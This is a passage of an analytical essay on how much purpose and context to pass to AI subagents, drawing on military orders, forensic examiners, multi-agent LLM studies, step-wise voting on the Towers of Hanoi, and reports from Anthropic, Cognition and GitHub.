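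Ought listed further flaws in its experiment. Its staff wrote the claims and arguments, knew the experiment's purpose, and chose claims that suited arguments of this size. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. Ought asked them to report this and discarded their ratings, treating knowledge of the other steps as contamination, much as a forensic laboratory would treat news of a confession. Ought never let a group of judges see a whole argument at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the isolation itself impaired their judgment.

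### Makers and judges

Shattuck's officers and the relay programmers had to produce something, while the fingerprint examiners and Ought's judges had to evaluate something that already existed. People fail at these jobs in different ways. Producers tend to continue a task after it has stopped being useful, and knowing the purpose could help prevent this. Evaluators tend to see what they expect, and a suggestive story adds to their expectations. The Army may therefore be right to tell a company commander the intent, and a laboratory may also be right to hide a confession from an examiner.

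The leaf on page 212 evaluates a sum and an unclear entry, then decides what to write in its reply. If people are a guide, it would do best to learn the purpose after evaluating them and before deciding what to write, but no experiment has tested that order on a task of this kind. None of these researchers gave people the same task with and without a neutral statement of its purpose. Among the studies of evaluators, Hall and Player's came closest, and no study of producers is comparable. Shattuck tested only one level up, from company to battalion, so the Army's preference for two levels has no experimental support.

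The missing experiment would be hard to run with officers. Suppose, again, that company commanders who knew only their task would choose what the battalion commander wanted 20 per cent of the time, and those who also knew the intent would do so 34 per cent of the time. To detect that difference reliably, a researcher would need about 160 decisions in each group. The total of about 320 is ten times as many as Shattuck collected over several weeks from four battalions. The number needed would be higher still because each officer makes several decisions and shares a commander with others. The researcher would also have to include orders that still fit the situation, to find out how often knowing the intent leads an officer to depart from a plan that was working.

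## How much context to pass to an AI subagent

An experiment that would need hundreds of decisions by officers is much easier to run on AI subagents. A researcher can give one copy of a model a subtask, give another copy the same subtask with a sentence about its purpose, and repeat this as often as the budget allows. No published experiment seems to do this. The comparisons published in 2026 vary how much earlier work a subagent inherits, or whether there are subagents at all.

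One reason may be that benchmark questions rarely have a purpose beyond being answered. For example, a question in GAIA, which Ruan and colleagues used to test their orchestrator, is how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a museum exhibition have a visible hand. An orchestrator can pass that question down, but GAIA gives no reason for wanting the number. Testing whether it helps to pass down the purpose would require tasks that have one, such as judging a vaccine, and some instructions that don't serve that purpose.

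Such a test could estimate two quantities in the break-even model. One is *r*, the chance that a worker who knows the purpose repairs an instruction that does not fit. A researcher could measure *r* to within ten percentage points by planting about a hundred bad instructions. The other is *d*, the extra errors that knowing the purpose causes when the instruction does fit. It is harder to measure because distinguishing an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 7 per cent takes about 2,200 subtasks in each group. Even at 79 cents a run, the average that Ruan and colleagues report for a whole GAIA question with Gemini 3 Flash, the 4,400 runs would cost about $3,500.

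### Passing down the history

The averages that Ruan and colleagues printed for their three conditions do not match their scores by level of difficulty. Those scores fit a sample of 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard questions, which gives these numbers of correct answers:

| Passed to subagents | Easy (19) | Medium (27) | Hard (4) | Total (50) | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 86% |
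| Whole history | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 84% |
| Selected findings | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) | 96% |

Selected findings led by four questions. If the conditions differed only on those four, one condition would win all of them by chance one time in eight.

Another result from the same paper is also a reason for caution. The system normally passes selected findings, and this way it answered 80 per cent of all 165 GAIA questions correctly, its best result with any model. At its success rate on each difficulty level, it should have answered about 41 of these fifty questions correctly, but it answered 46. Either the fifty questions were easier than usual, which would not affect the comparison, or the run was lucky, which could explain the whole lead.

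The template for GAIA subagents includes the original question, so we can probably learn little from the test about the effect of passing down the overall purpose. The template for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, also includes the question, but the template for SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, has no separate field for it.

An instruction can reveal the root task even without that field. In the zodiac example, the orchestrator told its first subagent to find the exhibition, examine each of the twelve figures and report the final count, which is the entire question plus some suggested steps. So the subagents in all three conditions probably knew the root task and differed only in what they knew about the situation.

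The same example shows how sharing selected findings can help. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves. The orchestrator passed this on to the sixth, and later subagents checked whether any other figure lacked a visible hand. The system eventually gave the correct answer, eleven.

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) instead varies how much of the plan a model sees, using conversations with a simulated user that follow a flowchart. In one condition, a program gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the prompt for the current step. In the other, the same model sees the whole flowchart from the start. According to the title, the whole flowchart works better, but the two conditions differ in more than context. In the step-by-step condition, a separate call to the model chooses the next step, so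 a wrong choice could spoil a conversation even if every step had enough context. The whole flowchart also gives the model the other steps but not the reason for the procedure.

### One searcher or several

In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues tested delegation on tasks that should suit it well. Each task required several unrelated facts: the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, the economic growth of four countries, or the launch years of four products. No answer depends on another, so these tasks are easier to separate than Simon's rooms, which still exchange a little heat.

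They compared four set-ups using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. In the first, the model answered from memory, and in the second, it searched the web itself. In the other two, it acted as an orchestrator that had no web access and sent questions to subagents that did. Under forced delegation, the orchestrator had to send every question to a subagent, while under optional delegation it could answer directly when it knew the answer. They told the orchestrators to make each subtask self-contained. A subagent saw only its subtask, and the orchestrator saw only the subagent's final answer.

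Half of the test sets asked about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data end, and the other half asked about later facts. The table shows average accuracy across models and types of question:

| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| One agent that searches | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
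| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation made little difference for older facts but lowered scores by about ten points for newer ones. A shortage of searches probably doesn't explain the drop, because the orchestrator had a larger total allowance. For five books, the single agent could make ten searches and open fifteen pages, while the orchestrator could start ten subagents that together made twenty searches and opened thirty pages. But each subagent could search only twice, while a single agent could spend more of its allowance on a difficult title.

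The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen3-30B did better with forced delegation than alone in six of its eight test sets, by as much as 25 points. GPT-5 lost the most accuracy from forced delegation, falling from 0.89 alone to 0.35 on economic growth in 2025. That one result accounts for more than a third of the nine-point average gap between forced delegation and a single agent.

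Delegation hid the user's request from the subagents and the search results from the orchestrator, so the scores cannot show which of the two changes hurt performance. Stojanovska and colleagues looked for clues in the messages between the orchestrator and the subagents.

### When the orchestrator guesses wrong

Orchestrators often added details the user had not given. The book requests listed titles without saying they were books, and GPT-5 usually filled in what kind of work each title was. Under forced delegation, 93 per cent of these additions were right for books published before the cutoff, but only 6 per cent for later ones.

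One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with that title, and the subagent correctly reported that the song came out in 2015. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked its subagent about a film. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 passed that year on to the user.

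Like the leaf on page 212, the second subagent had the relevant fact but no reason to mention it. If it had also seen the user's request, it could have recognized that "film" was the orchestrator's guess, and it might have reported the novel. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this, since none of their set-ups showed subagents the original request.

Their figures suggest that bad instructions can be common. On books published after the cutoff, GPT-5 scored 0.91 alone and 0.60 with forced delegation. If wrong guesses caused only a third of that gap, about one instruction in ten did not fit, well above the break-even model's threshold of 3.8 per cent. It is unknown how often a subagent with the original request would notice and repair such an instruction.

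A single agent also makes wrong guesses in its searches. After the cutoff, 63 per cent of the details GPT-5 added about the kind of work were right when it did its own searching. But a single agent remembers which details it guessed and can drop them when the results suggest otherwise, while a subagent can't tell which parts of its instruction came from the user.

Correct additions help, so telling orchestrators to add nothing would not be a good remedy. For a book called *Sebring*, the orchestrator named the author, which helped the subagent find the right work. A smaller change would be to mark each addition as a guess, but Stojanovska and colleagues tested neither change.

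An orchestrator's wrong guesses do less damage when the subagent reports them. In the zodiac example, the orchestrator first suggested some catalogue numbers that belonged to unrelated drawings. The subagent said so, and the orchestrator ruled those numbers out in its next instruction.

### Failures that stay with the subagent

Websites often block automated visitors. When this happened, single agents still answered about 73 per cent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent under forced delegation and 52 per cent under optional delegation. A single agent sees the block and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns about it only if the subagent reports it. Otherwise, the orchestrator may send another subagent to the same page, as happened with the World Bank's website.

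Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report every page they could not open. GPT-5's accuracy on economic growth rose by eight or nine points, while gpt-oss-120b's fell by about as much. These changes are hard to interpret because each test had only thirty requests, and three of the four new scores lie within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the old score, with the fourth just outside.

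In the break-even model, escalation depends on both the subagent noticing a problem and the parent being able to fix it. The new instruction addressed only whether the subagent notices. These orchestrators could not search or open pages, so when a subagent reported a blocked page, they could only send out another subagent, perhaps with a better suggestion of where to look.

After the cutoff, orchestrators also delegated the same question again in about 9 per cent of the cases where the subagent had already answered correctly. In one case, a subagent correctly gave 2016 as the year of a novel. The orchestrator, gpt-oss-120b, saw that answer without the evidence behind it and overruled the subagent because it "thought" the year was 2022.

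The orchestrator could read the subagent's full transcript, including every tool call, instead of only a short debrief, as it does in one set-up in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. But as Stojanovska and colleagues point out, this fills the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation was supposed to keep out of it.

Ruan and colleagues use a compromise. When a subagent finishes, a separate model reads the subagent's full record alongside the root task and writes five to ten bullet points on what the subagent completed and what remains. The orchestrator reads these points and the subagent's own short report, but not the full record. Because the separate model has the root task, it may include something the subagent saw but was not asked about. It might have caught the novel that the subagent passed over three times. Ruan and colleagues did not report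 results without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

### Longer jobs at work

Delegation may help more on tasks long enough to crowd a single agent's context than on short ones like looking up facts. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 166 workplace tasks, such as managing an online course, analysing company data or preparing a presentation from research papers. Annotators judged that 89 of the tasks would benefit from subagents and the other 77 would not. Eight models did every task twice, once alone and once with the option of starting specialised subagents.

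Delegation usually cost more, and its effect on task completion depended on the model. With subagents, Qwen3.8-Max completed 10.2 percentage points more of the tasks for about $1.00 more per task. Kimi K3 improved by the same amount and cost about 40 cents less per task. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.20 more per task and completed fewer tasks. It used subagents on 93.5 per cent of the tasks that did not need them, compared with 16.8 per cent for Kimi K3. Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse with subagents than alone. Kimi K3 may have been more familiar with the test software, which was built on Kimi Code, from the same company.

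Ding and colleagues also gave one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the annotators' plan for when to delegate and which kinds of subagent to use. On the tasks it delegated, its success rate was almost the same as when it worked alone. Its scores imply that it took about 13 per cent fewer steps on the tasks it solved, at more than three times the cost. The plan did not specify how much each subagent should know about the job, and none of the study's four set-ups varied that.

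They then classified all 1,328 pairs of runs by whether the option to delegate had helped (625 pairs) or hurt (703 pairs). But in 559 of these pairs, the main agent had the option and still did everything itself. The run with the option did better in 305 of those and worse in 254. Subagents cannot have caused those differences, which must come from the longer instructions describing delegation or from ordinary variation between runs.

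Delegation helped in 320 of the remaining 769 pairs and hurt in 449. Many of the gains came from keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context and from doing subtasks in parallel. In more than half of the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, the main agent had built on a subagent's failed work. This agrees with what Stojanovska and colleagues found on much shorter tasks.

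These studies share a weakness as evidence about context. Changing how agents are organised also changes the prompts, the tools and the number of model calls, so a difference in scores may have little to do with what each subagent knew. Ruan and colleagues avoided this by changing a single field in the prompt, but their test had only fifty questions, so it could reliably detect only gaps of at least about fifteen points.

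### Checking against the original request

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to adopting the Army's view as a rule for software. The system splits an everyday request, such as revising a slide deck, into at most six subtasks and does them in order. It keeps the original request as the "global intent" that every subtask must serve. Later subtasks receive the answers and files from earlier ones but not the full record of how they were produced. A verifier then compares the finished product with the original request and sends any faults back for repair.

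They tested the system on 104 tasks with GLM-5.2, switching the splitting and the final check on and off:

| Set-up | Average score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

The test did not include a version that split the request and then withheld the original from the subtasks, so it does not show whether the global intent rule helps. The final check, which used the original request, improved the score as much as splitting did and took about two extra minutes instead of ten.

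Even that gain probably came partly from variation between runs. With only the final check switched on, the verifier sent about four of the 104 tasks back for repair. To produce the whole 3.3-point improvement, those four tasks' scores would have had to rise by an average of about 0.86 on a scale that stops at 1. Each of the simpler set-ups also beat the full system on 12 to 17 tasks.

The check worked well in one of their examples. A user wanted a presentation on the meanings of flowers updated from Wikipedia, with a new picture and one slide removed. The first subtask collected the text and the image, but the second failed with a file error. The system reported the failure when it combined the results, the verifier detected that the presentation was missing, and the repair stage produced it.

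A missing file is easy to see in the finished product. In the vaccine tree, by contrast, a verifier that knew the panel's question but read only the final verdict would find thirty consistent tables and no mention of people who withdrew. To learn about them, it would have to read page 212 itself, or the leaf that read the page would need a reason to report the footnote.

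## Language models working in small isolated steps

The designers of factored cognition hoped to keep errors out of the finished product by using steps so small that someone could check each one by itself or repeated answers could outvote the mistakes. Language models can now do the workers' job, so researchers have been able to test this.

### Errors in the book summaries

OpenAI's tree for summarising novels split a typical book into about 200 leaves of roughly 600 tokens each, with three levels above them to combine the summaries. Each summariser received its own text and earlier summaries, but nothing from later in the book.

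The summariser had too little context for one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the summariser reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of working from local context. Telling the summariser the purpose of its summary would not have helped, because it lacked a fact about the situation.

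On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated summaries of whole books significantly lower than summaries at any single step. One reason is that, at the upper levels, they compared each summary with the shorter summaries it came from, not with the novel. If a leaf summary included a marriage proposal, the raters one level up would accept it as fact, even if the novel had none. Checking each step by itself took little effort, but it could not remove an error that had already got past a lower step.

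Wu and colleagues wanted to let raters consult the original text when the lower summaries were confusing or contradictory, but their models could only read short passages, and the raters' job would have become harder. Raters also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Coherence fell further up the tree, where the most errors had accumulated, so the checking was least reliable there.

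Wu and colleagues found that training on the whole tree produced no better book summaries than training on one group of leaves and their parent. A final round of training made the largest model worse at every level, and they could not explain why or rule out a bug in their code.

### Sub-questions answered in separate contexts

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A reviewer learns little from reasoning that is unfaithful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question makes the reasoning more faithful. The model in the study, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

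The model answered questions in three ways. In chain of thought, it reasoned step by step and then answered. In a second method, it wrote sub-questions and answered them one after another in a single context. In factored decomposition, it wrote the sub-questions, answered each in a fresh context without the original question, and then used the collected answers to choose a final answer. For example, to say whether one band formed before another, it would ask separately for the year each formed.

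They then inserted a mistake into a step of the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and counted how often its final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
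| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The question-and-answer format without isolation (middle column) produced about 19 of the 24 points by which the model became more sensitive to mistakes. But it also made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion, and only separate contexts protected against that. A worker that is asked when a band formed and never sees the user's opinion cannot lean towards it. Some influence remained, probably because the model still saw the user's message when it wrote the sub-questions and chose the final answer.

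The suggestion hinted at the answer, like the confession in the fingerprint experiments, rather than neutrally stating the purpose of the work. So the result supports hiding opinions from workers more than it supports hiding the reason for the work.

Answering each sub-question in a separate context lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with using the same format in one context. Part of the loss may have come from splitting problems badly. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that nobody could answer without the rest of the problem, then asked it again without fixing it, although Radhakrishnan and colleagues had refined their examples partly to prevent this. If every question came with a wrong suggestion, chain of thought would score about 65 per cent and separate contexts about 73. Separate contexts would give more correct answers overall than chain of thought once roughly one question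 in three came with a wrong suggestion.

When a model's final answer depends on its intermediate steps, a reviewer who checks those steps is checking the reasoning that produced the answer, but a wrong step that nobody checks is more likely to make the answer wrong.

These measurements cover one model from 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing later research, describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together, so the gains may not carry over to current models. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that splitting a question does not supply facts the model lacks but does help it say "I don't know", which would make escalation work better. The main experiments used splits that people had verified by hand, which removes the kind of errors that Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran into.

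*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models able to solve each step of a mathematics problem may still fail to solve the whole problem. A stronger model wrote the steps as small, self-contained problems for a solver to answer one at a time, but the instructions allowed the solver to see the original problem alongside each step.

### A million moves without an error

A striking success for small steps comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The leading models of 2025, working alone and without writing a program, usually failed beyond five or six disks.

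Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the twenty-disk puzzle with a system that gave each move to a separate call to a model. It worked like this:

1. A call receives the current position and the previous move, and replies with the next move and the position it leads to.
2. The system discards suspect replies and asks again.
3. Several calls answer the same step, each without seeing the others' replies, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
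4. The system accepts that answer and hands the new position to the next step.

A reply counted as suspect if it ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model made an early mistake about which disks were on top, then kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space. An earlier version of the software tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding them instead reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

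Meyerson and colleagues ran the full task once, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and requiring a lead of three votes. The system got every move right.

### How the voting formula works

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and suppose, as the worst case, that all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every vote in it. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. Since the original has exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. The two chances add up to one, which gives

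chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A task with *s* steps succeeds only if every vote is right, so its chance of success is this number raised to the power *s*. For a model that gets 99 moves in a hundred right, over 1,048,575 steps:

| Required lead *k* | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
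| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 3.1 for a lead of three and 4.1 for a lead of four. Increasing the lead from three to four therefore takes about a third more calls and raises the chance of success from 34 to 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues could use a lead of three because their model was right on more than 99 per cent of steps. With one error in a thousand steps, a lead of three gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success.

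The formula also explains why they gave each call only one move. A vote for a longer sequence helps only if every move in it is right, and if each move is right 99 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of hundred-move replies would be entirely right. For the same lead in votes, the total bill would be about 2.7 times as high with a hundred moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with a thousand.

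### What each call knew

Meyerson and colleagues say they gave each call the minimum it needed, but this included the overall purpose. Every prompt stated the rules, the goal of moving the whole stack to the third peg, and a complete strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

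The experiment therefore supports short steps and short memory, but it is weak evidence about withholding the purpose. The calls did not need the goal anyway, since the strategy and the position determine the next move.

Voting also could not have protected the run from a bad strategy. The strategy in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, calls that followed it perfectly would agree at every step and still leave the stack on the second peg after 2,097,151 moves. A call could in principle notice the problem, since it is given the third peg as the goal, but it would have to work out the rule about odd and even numbers for itself. The prompt's three-disk worked example offers a clue, because the smallest disk moves in the opposite direction there.

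In the terms of the break-even model, *q* was zero because Meyerson and colleagues knew the right strategy before they started. The puzzle also suits splitting into small steps because the position records everything that matters, each step has one right answer, and no later event can show that a correct move was a mistake. The leaf on page 212 has none of these advantages.

Meyerson and colleagues say openly that they tested execution, which means carrying out a plan, and not insight, which means working out how to do a task. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) adds that the voting is random repetition, not a definite check. Most of the system's error correction never compares a move with the rules of the puzzle, although a few lines of code could do so. One test for suspect replies comes closer by rejecting any position that does not contain each of the twenty disks exactly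 once.

### Steps that stay hard

Christiano expected repeated answers to correct errors because he was thinking of rare, independent lapses. Most of the million steps fit that assumption, but step 10,241 needed 18 votes. A step can remain undecided after 17 votes only if at least eight of them are wrong. If every vote independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of this happening anywhere in the run would be less than one in a trillion.

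The wrong replies all came from the model taking the first disk listed on a peg to be the top one, when the prompt lists disks from bottom to top. Their votes were split between two answers only because the model added the moved disk to the start of a list in some replies and to the end in others. The right answer's lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples, so the step was hard for the model but still solvable.

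A trial run would probably have missed this step. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step failed both times. But a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including any particular step out of a million.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where such steps are common. Checkers Jumping starts with a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces separated by one empty cell, and the player must swap the two rows by sliding and jumping. Pushkin and Abbé gave each call the strategy and the current position and asked for one move. They then added the same kind of voting, with a lead of three. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle:

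| Pieces of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| With voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| With voting and looking ahead | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Length cannot explain the result in the middle row, since the version with 15 pieces takes 255 moves and the one with 16 takes 288. With 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, in the same way. By the formula, requiring a larger lead then makes the right move less likely to win. If a vote is right 40 per cent of the time and the wrong votes agree, a lead of three picks the right move 23 per cent of the time and a lead of ten less than 2 per cent. One such wrong move is enough to ruin the solution, because later calls receive only the current position, with nothing to show that it is wrong.

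On the hardest moves that Pushkin and Abbé examined closely, the models usually miscounted a long run of identical pieces and returned a board with one piece too few or too many. In the Towers of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which makes it easier to copy a position correctly. Numbering the pieces might remove the problem, though Pushkin and Abbé did not try it.

Their comparison also left out the step that discards suspect replies. They doubt that this step would catch errors a model makes confidently, but counting the pieces would reveal a board of the wrong length, much as the test in the Hanoi system reveals a missing disk. The table therefore shows that voting on isolated steps can fail, but not whether the whole system of Meyerson and colleagues would.

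Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model slightly more context. When the first votes on a move disagree, the system prompts the model for the next eight moves instead of one, and also prompts it again from the previous position. GPT-5.2 often got a hard move right when it started from an earlier position, but failed when it had to make that move first. The method raised o4-mini's success rate on the 13-piece puzzle from 0 to 76 per cent, using nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone. Different models also had difficulty with different moves, which suggests that voting would work better with a mixture of models than with one.

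The more strongly votes are correlated, the less each one adds. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses the standard result that *N* votes with pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred votes are equivalent to about three independent ones. As votes are added, accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

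Correlated errors seem to be a bigger problem in whole programming tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that coding agents' repeated attempts to fix the same fault mostly succeeded or failed together, with a correlation of at least 0.71 in all four settings. If votes were that correlated, a hundred would be worth about 1.4 independent votes.

### Tasks without a known list of steps

No 2026 study seems to have repeated the million-step result on a task whose steps nobody knew beforehand. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues had.

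The nearest attempt is a small trial in the original paper, in which the model itself proposed how to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and how to combine the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95 per cent of six-digit ones right. Meyerson and colleagues call this preliminary. The task also favors the method, because textbooks describe many ways to split a multiplication.

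Where good splits are harder to find, the results are weaker. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) reports a test in which small models chose their own sub-goals while writing a short program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Llama-3.1-8B solved 15 of 200 tasks this way, compared with 5 when it wrote the program in one go. The best of the three models solved only 20. Each model had one attempt per task and no special training, so the test shows a gain from splitting but not how large that gain could be.

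Other researchers doubt that the method will work on less structured tasks. *InfiAgent* (2026), which describes a general-purpose agent, says the method has limited applicability to open-ended research. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that this kind of guarantee requires the next step from every correct intermediate state to have some chance of producing another correct state. Open-ended writing, planning without intermediate checks, and tasks whose individual steps can't be tested for correctness may not meet this condition.

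Knowing the steps is not enough either if one step's answer affects the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies value added tax, where taxing a sale takes five decisions: what kind of goods they are, which country's rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer, rather than the seller, must account for the tax. The steps are the same every time, but a mistake about the kind of goods can bias all the other decisions. Ten calls voting on the rate could all agree and still be wrong, because they chose the rate for a different kind of goods.

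## What safety tests and deployed AI systems show

Companies that sell AI agents had to decide how much to tell a subagent before anyone had run careful experiments on the question. Several have since described what went wrong in their systems and what they changed. Their accounts can establish that something happens and suggest why, but a builder who changes several things at once without running the older version for comparison cannot tell which change helped. Most of these builders also have a product to promote.

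### Opposite advice in the same week

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts several subagents to search the web in parallel, and writes an answer from what they return. At first the lead agent sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format for its reply, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

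This remedy makes the instruction longer. Like the handbook for Claude Code, the list does not include why the user wants the research. A subagent that knew the user was planning this year's chip orders would have had a reason to ignore 2021. Knowing the purpose would not have stopped the other two subagents from duplicating each other's search, because only the lead agent could see both tasks.

On Anthropic's internal test, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent, but it probably also read far more. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Extra reading may therefore account for much of the system's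 advantage, regardless of what the subagents knew about their purpose.

A day before Anthropic published its account, Walden Yan of Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and the final agent has to combine them.

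Yan thinks sending both subagents the original request would not be enough, because a real request develops over a long conversation and the orchestrator learns more while deciding how to split the job. He would also pass on the full record of what earlier agents did. Even then, two subagents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may clash in style. He recommended a single agent that does the parts in order, with a separate model to compress the history when it grows too long.

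His example shows the difference between purpose and situation. Knowing the game's name would probably have kept the first subagent from drawing Mario's world. But neither subagent could have learned the other's style from the name, because neither had chosen a style when the work began.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also thought that multiple agents were a poor fit for tasks in which they must share context or depend on one another, such as most coding. Edits to the same program often interfere with each other, which rarely happens with web searches. Yan noted that Claude Code's subagents at the time usually answered a well-defined question and wrote no code.

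### What builders changed in 2026

By the following April, Cognition was running several agents on one job but letting only one make changes. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes three arrangements, each passing on a different amount of context.

The first adds a reviewer that reads the code Devin has written and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58 per cent of them severe. Cognition found that the reviewer works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's context. Yan's explanation is that the reviewer has to reason backwards from the code, so it may question an insecure design that the coding agent accepted because the user had asked for it. The reviewer also has less to read, and models tend to miss details in a long context. The coding agent, which knows what the user wanted, then decides which findings to act on.

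The order resembles the unmasking procedure in forensic laboratories. But Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that did share the context, so nobody outside Cognition can judge how much the clean start helps. The clean start also removes both the purpose and hours of accumulated material, and the improvement could come from removing either one.

In the second arrangement, a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one, which Cognition calls a "smart friend", when the job gets difficult. The stronger model receives the whole context and a broad question, such as what to do next. Cognition encourages it to raise issues the cheaper model did not ask about. If the cheaper model has not opened an important file, the stronger model should tell it to read the file and ask again, rather than guess at the contents. A leaf with these instructions would very likely have mentioned the footnote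 on page 212.

This arrangement depends on the cheaper model detecting when it needs help, which is the quantity *c* in the break-even model. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak at this for the arrangement to be worthwhile, but it worked when both models were among the strongest available.

In the third arrangement, a manager splits a large job among copies of Devin. Managers trained on small jobs wrote instructions that were too detailed, which did harm when the manager did not know the code well. This is the same fault as GPT-5's wrong guess that a novel was a song. The managers also assumed that the other agents could see what they saw. The agents did not report to the manager discoveries that should have changed what the other agents were doing. Cognition is still working on all three faults.

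GitHub has better evidence, because it compared two versions of its programming assistant, Copilot CLI, in live use. The assistant had been starting subagents for simple edits. A subagent would search again for files that the main agent had already found, sometimes with an outdated path, while the main agent waited. GitHub changed the guidance so that the main agent does focused work itself. When it does delegate, it should state:

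- what the user asked
- what it already knows
- which part the subagent is responsible for
- what kind of result it needs back

The first item is the root task and the second is the situation, so GitHub asks for more than an instruction. Tool failures per session fell by 23 per cent and 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 5 per cent, with no loss of quality. GitHub attributes this mostly to avoiding unnecessary subagents and giving the others less work. The test therefore supports delegating less often, as did the controlled comparisons of single agents with teams, but it cannot show whether including the user's request improved the handoffs.

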